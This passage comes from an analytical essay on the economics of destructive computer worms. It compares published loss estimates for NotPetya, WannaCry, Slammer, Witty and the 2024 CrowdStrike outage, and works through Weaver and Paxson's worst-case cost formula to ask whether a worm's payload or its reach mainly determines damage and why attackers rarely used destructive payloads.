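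| Mondelez (food) | about $150 million | $180 million | $84 million for investigation and restoration, plus lost sales |
| Nuance (medical transcription) | $68 million | $92 million | $68 million in lost revenue and $24 million for restoration |

The first figures were often too low because the disruption was still going on. Kerner reported that FedEx's $300 million figure covered a single quarter. Six weeks after the attack, TNT was still handling some operations and customer service by hand. In the indictment, prosecutors put losses at about $400 million for FedEx and more than $500 million for an unnamed American drug company, evidently Merck. They described these sums as money spent on responding and recovering, but the companies' own figures include lost sales, so that description seems too narrow.

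Lost business made up a large part of these totals. Nuance lost nearly three times as much in revenue as it spent on restoration. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, but it kept most of its cargo moving using manual processes, and its volume fell by only 20 per cent. Some sales were only delayed. Beiersdorf, a German maker of skin care products, reported that €35 million of sales had moved from one quarter to the next. The cost of permanently lost data is harder to estimate. SecurityWeek reported that TNT had warned it might never recover some of its business data.

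Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, and the losses they gave for these total about $1.8 billion. They then compared firms that bought from a supplier that NotPetya had hit with firms that did not, and estimated that the affected customers' profits fell by a total of at least $7.3 billion, about four times the direct losses. The damage was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. Many affected customers coped by spending their reserves and drawing on bank credit, and they became more likely to find new suppliers and drop the old ones. The fourfold figure also appears in the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva 2023).

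This makes the $10 billion figure look plausible, since direct and customer losses together come to about $9 billion. But four-fifths of that sum fell on businesses because their suppliers had stopped working, whether or not the worm reached their own computers, so an estimate that left these businesses out would be far lower. The study also excluded hospitals, government agencies and all firms in Ukraine and Russia. Axios cited an ESET estimate that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, which would make leaving out Ukrainian firms a very large omission. But ESET is an antivirus company and is better placed to count infections than money, so the 80 per cent may not be a share of financial losses.

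### Comparison with WannaCry

WannaCry, which disrupted the National Health Service in May 2017, seems a natural comparison. Both worms used EternalBlue and they appeared about six weeks apart, but WannaCry carried ransomware and NotPetya carried a wiper. Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (2022) put WannaCry's losses at about $4 billion and its speed at up to 10,000 computers an hour. The figure for NotPetya is $10 billion, which might suggest that the wiper made the damage two and a half times as great.

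The pair does show that worms that spread the same way can carry either kind of payload, which supports Weaver and colleagues' view that a worm's payload is independent of how it travels. Slammer may have been too small to hold a destructive payload, as Panko argued, but NotPetya had no such limit. It crossed national borders within hours and still destroyed the data on the machines it reached.

The ratio of two and a half is much less reliable, because both totals are rough and WannaCry stopped early. According to the National Audit Office, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the worm on the evening of the first day, after which it stopped locking devices. Nobody knows what WannaCry would have cost if it had run for another week, so part of the gap between the totals may be due to the researcher's quick work rather than the payloads.

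The worms also reached different victims. WannaCry searched the internet for any machine with the flaw, so it hit a scattered collection of organisations. NotPetya started inside companies that did business in Ukraine and followed their private connections to the central systems of some of the world's largest shipping, delivery and drug companies. Losing those systems would have been expensive under almost any payload. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, which Crosignani and colleagues attributed to its systems not being fully connected to one another.

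After WannaCry, every organisation had a good reason to install Microsoft's patch against EternalBlue, though millions of machines still lacked it. NotPetya could infect even patched machines if it could log in with a stolen administrator's password. It could therefore take over a larger share of a company's computers than WannaCry could have, and it is much harder for a company to keep working when nearly every machine is down than when a few are.

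The practical difference between the wiper and ransomware payloads was also smaller than it sounds. A ransomware victim who refuses to pay, or who pays and receives nothing, has to rebuild and restore from backups just as a wiper's victim does. The difference is greatest for victims without usable backups, who have some chance of recovering their data after a ransomware attack but almost none after a wiper attack.

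In some ways, a lesser-known program, XData, resembles NotPetya more closely than WannaCry does. ESET first noticed it on 18 May 2017. Like NotPetya, it entered through M.E.Doc, struck mostly in Ukraine and moved through company networks with stolen passwords. Its encryption was reversible, and after somebody posted the master keys on a public forum, ESET published a decryption tool. The episode attracted little attention, though ESET suspected that it might have been a test for a more effective attack. XData also spread much less widely than NotPetya, which used EternalBlue as well as stolen passwords. The damage may have stayed small because victims could get their files back, or because there were few victims.

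## How much of the damage does the payload explain?

NotPetya is hard to compare with WannaCry or XData because the worms had different victims as well as different payloads. Weaver and Paxson's 2004 paper *A Worst-Case Worm*, the source of the $50 billion estimate, contains a formula that lets us hold a worm's reach fixed and change only what it does to each machine.

### Weaver and Paxson's formula

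Weaver and Paxson imagined a government trying to do as much economic harm as it could to American businesses and public bodies. Bekker reported that their hypothetical attacker had experienced programmers, months to prepare and large networks to test on. The worm would exploit a previously unknown flaw in the Windows file-sharing service, for which there would be no patch, and Weaver and Paxson assumed that it would infect 50 million computers. In support, they noted that eight million machines infected with the Blaster worm had contacted Microsoft for the removal tool, although Microsoft had released a patch almost a month before Blaster appeared.

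Their formula divides the damage per host into four parts:

total damage = machines infected × (restoration + downtime + expected data loss + expected hardware loss)

Restoration is the direct cost of getting a machine working again, which they put at $20. Downtime is 16 hours of lost work, or two working days, at $35 an hour. The last two terms are expected losses, meaning the cost of a loss multiplied by its probability. They allowed a one-in-ten chance of losing data worth $2,000 and a one-in-ten chance of hardware damage costing $2,600. The baseline for one machine is therefore:

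20 + (16 × 35) + (0.1 × 2,000) + (0.1 × 2,600) = $1,040

For 50 million machines, that comes to $52 billion. The paper's text gives the cost of hardware damage as $2,400 and its table uses $2,600, but the lower figure would only reduce the total to $51 billion. Higher values for the same variables raised the estimate to $103 billion.

Weaver and Paxson's formula excludes follow-on losses, which they described as hard to estimate and often grossly inflated, and any effect on critical infrastructure. *Estimating the cost of a Windows Armageddon* (Bradner, 2004) reports that they also counted damage to home computers as zero. Stuart Staniford, who had written the 2002 paper on large worms with them, was originally a third author but took his name off because he thought the estimate was too low. Bradner quoted him as saying that the damage could be "substantially larger".

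Some network operators thought the damage estimate was too high. In *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a post to their mailing list, Donelan (2004) pointed out that some people already rebuild their Windows computers several times a year, and asked whether a worm would add much if companies had budgeted for this. His point somewhat weakens the estimates for the cost of restoration and part of the downtime, but it doesn't affect the data and hardware losses, which make up $23 billion of the total. Rebuilding all of a company's machines at once is also much more disruptive than rebuilding them one at a time when work is slow.

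### Changing the payload and the reach

The variations below come from simple arithmetic on the baseline and do not appear in the paper. Witty, a 2004 worm that corrupted disks, infected about 12,000 machines.

| Assumptions | Cost per machine | Machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Paxson's baseline | $1,040 | 50 million | $52 billion |
| No data or hardware loss | $580 | 50 million | $29 billion |
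| No data or hardware loss, and only two hours of downtime | $90 | 50 million | $4.5 billion |
| Every machine loses its data | $2,840 | 50 million | $142 billion |
| Baseline payload with Witty's reach | $1,040 | 12,000 | $12.5 million |

The payload's share of the $52 billion depends on how much of the downtime it caused. If it caused none, it accounts for 44 per cent. If a worm that only spread would have caused two hours of downtime per user, the payload accounts for 91 per cent. Two hours is reasonable for a worm that a restart and a patch will remove, but it may be too short in general. Most sites took two days to recover from the Morris worm, which destroyed nothing, and Weaver and Paxson assumed the same downtime for a destructive worm.

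The number of machines infected varies much more than the cost per machine. A destructive payload multiplies the cost per machine by about 12, from $90 to $1,040, but Blaster infected eight million machines, more than 650 times as many as Witty's 12,000. In the formula, a worm that only spread, but reached 50 million machines, would cost as much as a fully destructive one that reached 4.3 million.

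This result depends partly on the assumption that only one machine in ten loses valuable data, which in practice means that most victims have a usable copy elsewhere. If the payload also destroyed the backups and every machine lost its data, the total would nearly triple to $142 billion, even before any rise in the value of what was lost. Hardware damage adds less to the total. Weaver and Paxson suggested physically preventing software from rewriting the chip that a computer needs to start up. By their formula, a complete fix of this kind would save $13 billion. Bradner objected that some machines can't be protected this way and that the work would be considerable.

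### A later model: the Bashe scenario

*Bashe attack* (2019), written by the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies for the cyber insurance research project CyRiM, models a similar outbreak in more detail. Its imaginary ransomware worm spreads by email and encrypts every device it can reach on a company's network. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore leads CyRiM, whose partners include the insurance market Lloyd's of London. The Cambridge Centre presents the scenario as a stress test, not a prediction.

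The scenario has three versions. In the mildest, the worm can attack 43.1 per cent of the world's devices and costs the world economy $85 billion. In the second, it can attack 97.3 per cent of them, which roughly doubles the share of companies infected and raises the loss to $159 billion. In the most severe, it infects about 35 per cent more companies than in the second and carries an added payload that permanently deletes backups, bringing the loss to $193 billion.

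That last step raises the loss by only 21 per cent, even though the number of infected companies rises by about 35 per cent and the payload becomes far more destructive. One reason is that many of the additional victims are small. For example, the infection rate rises from 8 to 14 per cent among small healthcare companies but stays at 10 per cent among large ones. The other reason is the low price put on lost data. CyRiM's guidance for insurers assumes that a company will spend $500 on recreating the data from each of five key computers, or $2,500 in all. Lloyd's *Bashe attack* (2019) puts the number of affected businesses at more than 600,000. At $2,500 each, the lost data would cost them about $1.5 billion, less than one per cent of the total.

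The scenario's designers assumed a low price for the data, so the scenario isn't evidence that a backup wiper adds little to the damage. A hospital that permanently lost its patient records would lose far more than $2,500.

CyRiM's cost per machine is also higher than Weaver and Paxson's. The mildest version infects nearly 30 million devices, which works out at about $2,800 each. (Lloyd's summary mentions the 30 million devices alongside the $193 billion loss, but the two figures come from different versions.) CyRiM included losses to suppliers and customers, which Weaver and Paxson left out, and it put the cost of investigating and cleaning up one computer at $350, compared with their $20. Both differences lend some support to Staniford's view that the 2004 estimate was low.

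### Three meanings of "main determinant"

The claim that the payload is the main determinant of a worm's damage might mean any of three things. The payload might account for the largest share of the cost per machine. It might be the best predictor of which past outbreaks cost the most. Or it might be the attacker's choice that, if made differently, would have changed a particular outbreak the most. The claim could easily be true in only one of these senses.

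In Weaver and Paxson's baseline, downtime makes up 54 per cent of the cost per machine, hardware loss 25 per cent, data loss 19 per cent and restoration 2 per cent. Downtime therefore costs more than all the hardware and data the payload destroys. Business interruption is also the largest item in CyRiM's scenario, making up 71 per cent of insurers' losses in the mildest version and 59 per cent in the most severe.

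The payload still matters here because it helps determine how long the machines are out of use, but the victim's preparations also affect this. In *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a review of the evidence by the US Congress's research service, Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) similarly wrote that how long computers are affected is an important determinant of the cost, and that restoring operations quickly may be almost as important for a company as keeping attackers out.

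### What past outbreaks cost

Poor records make it hard to judge whether the payload is the best guide to the cost of past outbreaks. For the outbreaks of 2001 to 2003, Cashell and colleagues compared estimates from two consulting firms, the British firm mi2g and Computer Economics in California. For later events, Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026) collected 93 published estimates for 24 costly incidents since 1998. Its sources include Cyence and Parametrix, which model cyber losses for insurers, and the research organisation Rand. CyRiM cites a higher figure for WannaCry from A.M. Best, which rates insurance companies.

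One incident in the table was not a worm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that stopped their Windows computers from working. There was no attacker, and the update destroyed no data.

| Outbreak | Machines | Effect of the payload | Recovery | Loss estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | 1,000–6,000 | None | Clean and patch | $100,000–$10 million (a Harvard researcher) |
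| Code Red, 2001 | Over 359,000 | Flooding attack that failed | Clean and patch | $2.62 billion (mi2g); $2.75 billion (Computer Economics) |
| Klez, 2002 | No count | Damaged data | Clean and restore from backup | $14.89 billion (mi2g); $0.75 billion (Computer Economics) |
| Slammer, 2003 | About 75,000 | None | Restart and patch | $1.05 billion (mi2g); $1.25 billion (Computer Economics) |
| SoBig, 2003 | No count | Sent junk mail and hid websites | Clean | $30.91 billion (mi2g); $1.10 billion (Computer Economics) |
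| Witty, 2004 | About 12,000 | Corrupted the disk | Reinstall and restore from backup | No estimate; $12.5 million by Weaver and Paxson's formula |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 300,000 | Encrypted files for ransom | Rebuild and restore from backup | $4 billion (Cyence); $8 billion (A.M. Best) |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No total; 49,000 at Maersk | Destroyed data | Rebuild and restore; some data possibly lost for good | $10 billion (often credited to the White House); $3–57 billion (Rand) |
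| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 8.5 million | No payload; machines stopped working | Delete one faulty file | $1.7 billion (Cyence); $5.4 billion (Parametrix) |

A worm's payload is an unreliable guide to how much damage it does. Mi2g's figures show Klez, which damaged data, costing 14 times as much as Slammer, a worm that didn't, but Computer Economics' figures show Slammer costing more. The most expensive worm in the table by mi2g's figures is SoBig, whose payload only let spammers use the victim's computer.

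The number of machines affected explains the damage no better. The CrowdStrike update stopped about 28 times as many machines as WannaCry infected, but it cost less than half as much, according to Cyence's figures.

Dividing each loss by the number of infected machines gives equally strange results. Slammer comes to between $14,000 and $17,000 per machine and WannaCry to between $13,000 and $27,000, which makes a worm with no payload about as costly per machine as one that encrypted its victims' files. But the totals include losses to people whose own machines weren't infected, so these figures don't measure damage per host. At $1,040 each, the 75,000 machines that Slammer infected would account for $78 million, under a tenth of either estimate. If the published totals are anywhere near right, nearly all of Slammer's cost came from clogged networks, which a formula that counts only infected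 machines leaves out.

Studies of share prices offer some indirect evidence on whether the kind of harm matters. Cashell and colleagues reviewed four such studies of attacks on particular companies. One, of 66 security breaches, found that attacks that only made a company's site unavailable were no less costly than more serious intrusions. Another, of 22 events, found that three days after the attack share prices had fallen by 3.6 per cent when attackers flooded a site, 15 per cent when they stole financial information such as card numbers, and only 1.5 per cent when they stole other customer information. These samples are small, hardly any worm resembles a theft of card numbers, and share prices reflect investors' expectations rather than what the company has spent. Still, the pattern does not suggest that an attack on data is always worse than an interruption.

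### The CrowdStrike failure

The CrowdStrike case separates loss of service from loss of data on a very large scale. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of the total. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that it nevertheless grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and left customers without banking or healthcare services. Microsoft said the effects were so broad because many of the organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike.

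The repair was simple. According to GeekWire, staff had to start each machine in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows used for repairs, and delete the faulty file. No one had to reconstruct lost data. But staff had to repeat these steps on a great many machines, and Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for manual repairs.

Estimates of the cost differ by a factor of three. Johansmeyer preferred Cyence's $1.7 billion to Parametrix's $5.4 billion, mainly because the higher figure was hard to reconcile with what insurers expected to pay. The real gap is wider, since Parametrix's report covered only the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The estimates come to $200 and $635 per machine. Weaver and Paxson's figure for a worm that destroys nothing is $580 per machine, or roughly $960 after inflation, so the real event cost less than their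 formula would predict. Many victims probably lost less than two full days of work.

An accident that destroys nothing can therefore cost billions. If the update had carried a destructive payload that caused the data and hardware losses in Weaver and Paxson's baseline, the extra cost would have been about $3.9 billion in 2004 prices, more than twice Cyence's estimate for the whole event.

### Why the loss estimates are so weak

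Damage estimates from mi2g and Computer Economics differ widely. For SoBig, mi2g's figure is 28 times Computer Economics's. Cashell and colleagues suggested that the firms might define an outbreak differently, with one counting as a single event what the other splits into several. Outsiders can't check this because both firms keep their methods private. Both also sold security services, so they stood to gain from alarming figures.

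Estimates of the trend also diverged. Between 1997 and 2003, annual losses doubled according to a survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, quadrupled according to Computer Economics, and rose a hundredfold according to mi2g. These sources weren't measuring quite the same thing, and mi2g's totals included damage to reputation and falls in share prices. Cashell and colleagues also called the underlying evidence anecdotal rather than statistical.

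Better evidence was hard to get because companies had reasons to keep breaches quiet. Admitting a breach could frighten customers and lenders, invite lawsuits, or show other attackers that the company's defences were weak. Technical staff might also fear for their jobs. When the US Census Bureau tested a survey on computer security, fewer than half of the companies answered. Many victims also didn't know how much they had lost. In the 2003 survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, 75 per cent of respondents reported financial losses, but only 47 per cent could quantify them.

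Agreement between estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate. The two consulting firms both put the damage from the Love Bug of 2000 at $8.75 billion, while Johansmeyer settled on $15 billion. He warned that several matching estimates may all come from one original that websites have copied from each other.

Johansmeyer rates mi2g more highly than most do. Donelan had called the firm well known "but not necessarily well respected", whereas Johansmeyer thought its figures credible and even took other experts' criticism as a sign of this. That is a weak argument, since experts also criticise bad estimates. Donelan lists the firm's figure for the MyDoom worm as $22.6 billion, while Johansmeyer lists it as $38.5 billion. Relying on mi2g has a large effect on Johansmeyer's history, because he used its figures to help choose his estimates for SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, which make up slightly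 over half of the inflation-adjusted total for all 24 events.

He openly acknowledges that his estimates involve guesswork. Chernobyl, the 1998 virus that could make a computer unusable, should be valuable for judging the cost of a destructive payload, but the only estimate he found ran from $250 million to "several billions". He chose $1 billion and described the result as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". For NotPetya, one of the estimates he kept was his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. His list omits Blaster, which infected at least eight million machines.

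Data like these can't show whether payload or reach better predicts an outbreak's cost, because the answer depends on which of two columns in the same table a researcher uses.

### When a whole company goes down

The losses individual companies reported after NotPetya are more reliable, and they show a different problem with the formula. According to CyRiM, Maersk reinstalled its 49,000 PCs and servers and 2,500 applications in ten days. Its loss of $200 million to $300 million works out to $4,100 to $6,100 per machine, four to six times Weaver and Paxson's baseline. Inflation explains only part of the gap.

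The same calculation for Merck would need a reliable count of its damaged machines, but the published accounts of its losses don't include one. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Crosignani and colleagues recorded $670 million, while a PropertyCasualty360 (2019) headline about whether the attack was an act of war put the sum at stake at $1.3 billion.

The figure is high because the formula is linear, with each additional machine adding the same amount to the bill, and not because Maersk's machines were unusually expensive to repair. A linear formula is reasonable when a worm hits a few machines in each of many organisations. An employee whose PC fails can borrow another one, and the servers that hold the bookings or the stock records are still running. When nearly every machine fails, there are almost none to borrow, and the PCs that survived are of little use without the servers. The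 company then stops earning money from staff and equipment that the worm never touched, such as ships, but still has to pay for them.

In CyRiM's scenario, a company's losses rise faster than its share of infected devices. A company with about 5 per cent of its devices infected loses revenue for up to 20 days, and the losses add up to about half a day's revenue. At about 50 per cent, the disruption lasts for 30 days and costs nearly seven days' revenue, about 14 times as much. These figures are assumptions, and real losses may rise more abruptly, because a single server can matter more than a thousand PCs.

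The loss per machine also has an upper limit, because a company can't lose more than all of its business. Maersk kept most of its cargo moving by hand, and its loss per machine would have been much higher if it hadn't.

The damage also depends on how a worm's victims are distributed. If 49,000 machines fail across 10,000 companies, most of those companies will have a minor disruption. If they all fail in one company, that company may stop operating, and so may customers who depend on it. A wiper is more likely to cause such a stoppage than a mild payload, but a worm that spreads easily inside a company's network also makes one more likely, whatever its payload. NotPetya was a wiper that spread easily inside networks, and we can't separate the two effects using Maersk's accounts.

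### What a different payload would have changed

In the remaining sense, the "main determinant" of a single outbreak's damage is the factor that would have made the most difference if the attacker had changed it alone. Reach and cost per machine count equally in the formula, so which one that is depends on how far each could realistically have changed.

The payload's share of the damage varies from worm to worm. Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of the machines with the flaw it exploited, so better spreading code could have increased its reach by about a ninth at most. Only a more harmful payload could have added much damage. WannaCry, by contrast, already encrypted files, but CyRiM estimated that it reached only about 0.1 per cent of 400 million eligible machines, and a researcher stopped it on the first day. Letting it spread for a week could have added far more damage than making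 it delete files instead of encrypting them.

Even so, a destructive payload might not have added much to Slammer's total cost. At the prices in Weaver and Paxson's formula, it would have added only about $70 million, compared with published estimates of more than $1 billion for the worm. At Maersk's loss of $6,100 per machine, it would have added about $460 million. To double the lower published estimate, the payload would have had to cost $14,000 per infected machine. That is possible, because many of the machines were database servers that whole organisations relied on, but nobody has measured it. If the published estimates are inflated, the payload's share would be larger.

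The payload's effect is much clearer with a larger worm. If Blaster cost each of its eight million victims only the $90 in the table above, the total was $720 million. With the destructive payload, the formula gives $8.3 billion for the same machines.

The argument about restraint concerns what attackers could have done to machines they had already infected, so it can hold even if payloads don't explain why one past worm cost more than another. The lack of a payload made the greatest difference in the outbreaks that reached the most machines.

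## Why destructive worms were rare

The destructive payloads that Weaver and colleagues cited in 2003 were mostly in viruses and email worms, such as Chernobyl and Klez. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, called Witty the first widely spread internet worm to damage the machines it infected. It appeared in March 2004, more than fifteen years after the Morris worm. Attackers may have held back during those years, but a worm might leave its victims' files intact for several other reasons.

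### What counts as restraint

An attacker showed restraint only if they had the ability and the opportunity to do harm and decided against it. A worm's code is rarely enough to establish all three, because a worm whose author had scruples can look exactly like one whose author couldn't write anything worse.

There are five common explanations for why destructive worms were rare. Destroying a machine stops the worm from spreading from it. The author may have lacked the skill. The author may have needed working machines to make money from them. The author may have feared punishment, retaliation or damage to their own side. The author may only have been curious, or may have thought that destroying people's data was wrong.

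A worm author who could erase a million disks but chooses not to, out of fear or moral scruples, is showing restraint. Lack of skill is never restraint. Leaving out a payload that would have stopped the worm after a few machines isn't restraint either, because the author never had the opportunity to do widespread damage. Curiosity alone doesn't count, because a curious author may never have wanted to do harm.

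Attackers motivated by profit are hard to classify. A spammer who considers erasing his victims' disks, but decides against it because it would cost him money, meets all three conditions for restraint. Most spammers probably never consider it, and those who do will hold back only while the machine is worth more to them intact.

### Destroying the machine stops it spreading the worm

A disease spreads only if each case causes, on average, more than one new case before the patient recovers or dies. The same is true of a worm. For one that probes random addresses, the condition early in an outbreak depends on a simple product:

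new infections per machine = probes sent before it fails × share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines

If the result is below one, the worm dies out.

Witty is a good test because it damaged its own hosts as it spread. It exploited a flaw in firewalls and other security products made by Internet Security Systems. Each infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses, overwrote a random section of its own disk, and repeated the process until it crashed. Shannon and Moore estimated that only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable. That is roughly one for every 358,000 of the 4.3 billion possible internet addresses.

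By these figures, one round of 20,000 probes would infect an average of 0.056 new machines. An infected machine therefore had to survive about 18 rounds, each ending in a disk write, to infect one other. At the average speed Shannon and Moore measured, 357 probes a second, this would have taken about 17 minutes.

Most machines lasted much longer than that, and about half were still active 12 hours after the outbreak began. In that time, a machine of average speed could send enough probes to infect 43 others, if that many had been left to infect. Most infected machines had slower connections and sent at most 60 probes a second, but even at 60 a second a machine would have passed the threshold in under two hours. Witty reached most of the vulnerable machines in about 45 minutes, before the damage had disabled many of them. Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, likewise concluded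 that the payload did immediate damage without significantly slowing the worm.

A more destructive payload would have ended the Witty outbreak. The worm started on about 110 machines, and if each had failed after its first round, together they would have infected only about six more. Few people would have noticed a worm that stopped at fewer than 120 machines, so some failed destructive worms may be missing from the record, making destructive worms look rarer than they were.

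This limit is much weaker when the vulnerable software is common. Weaver and Paxson's hypothetical worm had 50 million victims, or about one address in 86. In principle, a single round of 20,000 probes would reach more than 230 vulnerable machines. The real number would be lower because many would be behind firewalls, but a worm with that many targets could destroy each machine soon after infecting it and still spread.

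The limit also disappears if the damage is delayed. The Chernobyl virus, also known as CIH, began circulating in 1998 and spread to other program files when people ran infected programs. It did nothing destructive until 26 April, when it overwrote data on the disk and tried to overwrite the software that the computer needs to start. Until then, an infected machine worked normally and could keep passing the virus to others. A delay also gives antivirus companies time to find and remove the virus, but CIH still did serious damage in April 1999 because many people had not checked their machines.

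A destructive payload disables machines that the attacker could otherwise have used. Shannon and Moore found that machines infected with Witty dropped out much faster than those infected with earlier worms, and they believed that crashes caused by the payload were the main reason. Losing machines this quickly matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to use them for months, but hardly matters to one who only wants to do damage.

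### Lack of skill

Weaver and Paxson thought that testing would be the biggest hurdle for anyone building a worst-case worm. The worm has to work the first time on a huge variety of machines, and the attacker can't rehearse on the real internet. Payloads often fail. Code Red's flooding attack missed its target, and NotPetya's developers made mistakes in encrypting files, even though they seem to have had a government behind them.

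But lack of skill is a much better explanation for payloads that failed than for worms that carried none. Getting a worm to spread is harder than making it delete files. Weaver and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can develop damaging code separately and test it on one machine. They added that some of the harmless worms already released may have been tests of the spreading code alone. Attackers could also reuse another worm's spreading code. Slapper's author, for example, took the code of an earlier worm, Scalper, and added a new way of breaking in. Anyone who could get a worm onto 100,000 machines could probably have erased data on them too.

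Witty also casts doubt on Panko's argument that Slammer was too small to hold a destructive payload. Witty both spread and corrupted disks at 637 bytes, less than twice Slammer's size. A destructive version of Slammer might have needed to be somewhat larger, but lack of space would not have ruled it out.

Weaver and Ellis described Witty's author as "the first to combine both skill and substantial malice". They inferred the skill largely from the worm's timing. The security company eEye found the flaw that Witty exploited on 8 March 2004 and published a description of it on 18 March, and the worm appeared on the evening of the 19th, less than 48 hours later. The worm also had no significant bugs. Its author had avoided the usual mistakes in generating random addresses and had probably tested the worm, which Weaver and Ellis thought would have taken only a couple of computers. If so, testing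 was easier for a simple worm like Witty than for the elaborate one that Weaver and Paxson had imagined.

Weaver and Ellis took the choice of payload as evidence of malice. An opportunist could have used a fast, reliable worm to take control of every victim's machine, which would have been far more useful than corrupting the disks. They also doubted that the worm's author was only experimenting, because a private test could have shown whether the damage slowed the worm. They thought it more likely that the author wanted to damage the reputation of Internet Security Systems, disable its products ahead of another attack, or hurt a particular customer of the company.

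Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, traced the Witty worm to the single computer that launched it. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Analysis of the Witty Worm* (2005), Weaver explained that the worm's author had started from that machine with a list of known victims, including a US military base. This revised Weaver and Ellis's earlier inference that the author already controlled the 110 or so starting machines, which had suggested links to criminal hackers. The Schneier post also reported that the researchers saw the outbreak as at least partly a deliberate attack on the American military.

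Another commenter, Gary Longsine, disagreed. He argued that a few minutes of scanning could have produced the list, and that an attacker targeting the military could have confined the worm to military addresses. His second point is good, but the first is weaker because Weaver and Ellis had explained that vulnerable and safe machines responded to a scan in the same way unless the attacker broke in. The worm author's motive is still unclear, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for overwriting strangers' disks.

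Skilled programmers seldom wanted to cause damage. Those who were curious had no reason to destroy data, and those who wanted money could earn it from machines that still worked. Weaver and colleagues also thought that few people with a grudge had the patience and care needed to release a well-made, truly destructive worm. Shannon and Moore were less reassured, and warned that someone with minimal skill could by then break into thousands of machines. This suggests that Witty's author was unusual mainly in wanting to do harm.

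### Profit from working machines

Worms such as Sobig were useful to spammers only while the infected machines kept running. Shannon and Moore expected more attackers to use infected machines in this way. They considered botnets, which are networks of infected machines under one person's control, more dangerous than worms because the controller can quietly give the machines new jobs. An attacker with a botnet can also choose to destroy the machines later.

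Retadup shows how long a worm can remain valuable. It spread widely on USB sticks in 2017 and added each machine to a botnet. In 2019 French police took over its control servers and used them to delete the worm from more than 850,000 machines. According to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026), copies survived on old USB sticks and on computers with no internet connection. In 2024 unknown attackers re-registered the old control servers' web addresses. When someone plugs in an old infected stick, the worm now contacts those addresses for instructions and downloads a program that can install data stealers or ransomware. Kaspersky blocked about 15,000 attacks in the first nine months of 2026. The new controllers did not have to write a worm, and they had a commercial reason to keep the machines running, at least until they had finished stealing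 from them.

Conficker is the most puzzling case. It began spreading among Windows computers in late 2008 and infected millions of them. Its controllers could send new instructions to the infected machines. Journalists and security companies expected serious damage on 1 April 2009, when a new version was due to start looking for instructions in many more places, but nothing dramatic happened. Some machines later received a spam program and fake antivirus software, which was a small gain from a network of that size.

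Conficker's controllers could, at least for a time, have erased data on an enormous number of computers. The profit motive explains why they didn't, but not why they made so little money. They may have feared attention, since by then a coalition of companies and researchers was working to block the addresses the worm used to receive instructions. The blocking may also have made the network harder to use. The coalition's work quite possibly protected Conficker's victims more than any decision by its controllers did.

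A profit motive only gives an attacker a reason to avoid damage that earns nothing. It doesn't protect data from ransomware such as WannaCry. A ransomware criminal needs the victim to believe that the files can be recovered, but doesn't need the victim's computer to work in the meantime.

### Fear of punishment, retaliation and harm to one's own side

Fear of prison is a plausible reason for an individual to hold back, but clear cases are hard to find. Morris was caught and convicted, although he received no prison sentence. Slammer's author was still unidentified months afterwards, and finding the computer that launched Witty does not by itself identify the person who used it. A worm's author also risks being caught for releasing any worm, even a harmless one. Fear of prison would therefore prevent destructive payloads in particular only if the law threatened a much worse penalty for destruction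 and the author took that threat seriously.

Weaver and colleagues argued that destructive worms would appeal most to countries with little internet infrastructure of their own, because neither the worm nor a counter-attack could do them much harm. A highly connected country would have more to lose and therefore more reason to be careful. The researchers also thought anonymity would make such attacks attractive, since a government can deny them or try to make another country look responsible.

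Stuxnet is the best-known example of a government worm designed to limit unintended damage. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. It spread to many ordinary Windows computers but did nothing destructive on them. When it found industrial controllers arranged like those at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, it interfered with the speed of the centrifuges. It also had a built-in date on which to stop spreading.

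Stuxnet meets all three conditions for restraint. Its developers could destroy physical equipment, the worm was running on computers that had nothing to do with Natanz, and they deliberately kept the payload from acting on those computers. Their reasons may have included legal advice and concern about retaliation. But the need for secrecy would have led them to the same design, because a worm that wrecked random office computers would have attracted attention long before it reached the centrifuges.

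Political scientists disagree about whether cases like this reflect a general habit. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness catalogued cyber incidents between rival states and found them less frequent and less severe than talk of cyberwar had led people to expect. They attributed much of this to restraint, arguing that governments worry about escalation and harm to civilians and know that an enemy can copy a cyber weapon and use it against them.

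Lennart Maschmeyer's explanation relies much less on governments' good judgement. He argues that cyber operations involve a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. An operation has to exploit somebody else's system secretly, so attackers who hurry or try to cause more damage are more likely to be discovered or to lose control of the effects. Those who want control usually have to work slowly or accept a smaller effect. On this view, most operations are mild because causing more damage is difficult.

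NotPetya counts against a strong version of the restraint argument, since a government apparently released a destructive worm and accepted the risk to outsiders. It fits Maschmeyer's argument better, because the attackers did enormous damage quickly but lost control of where it spread. Stuxnet also fits that argument, because its precision took years of preparation.

The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion* describes a later attack that ESET attributed with high confidence to the GRU group accused of writing NotPetya. Another group, which ESET linked to Russian interests, broke into a Ukrainian grain logistics company in July 2025 and later handed its access to the GRU group. In September the GRU group erased data across the company's network by sending a command from a central point. It did not need a worm, which could have spread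 beyond its control.

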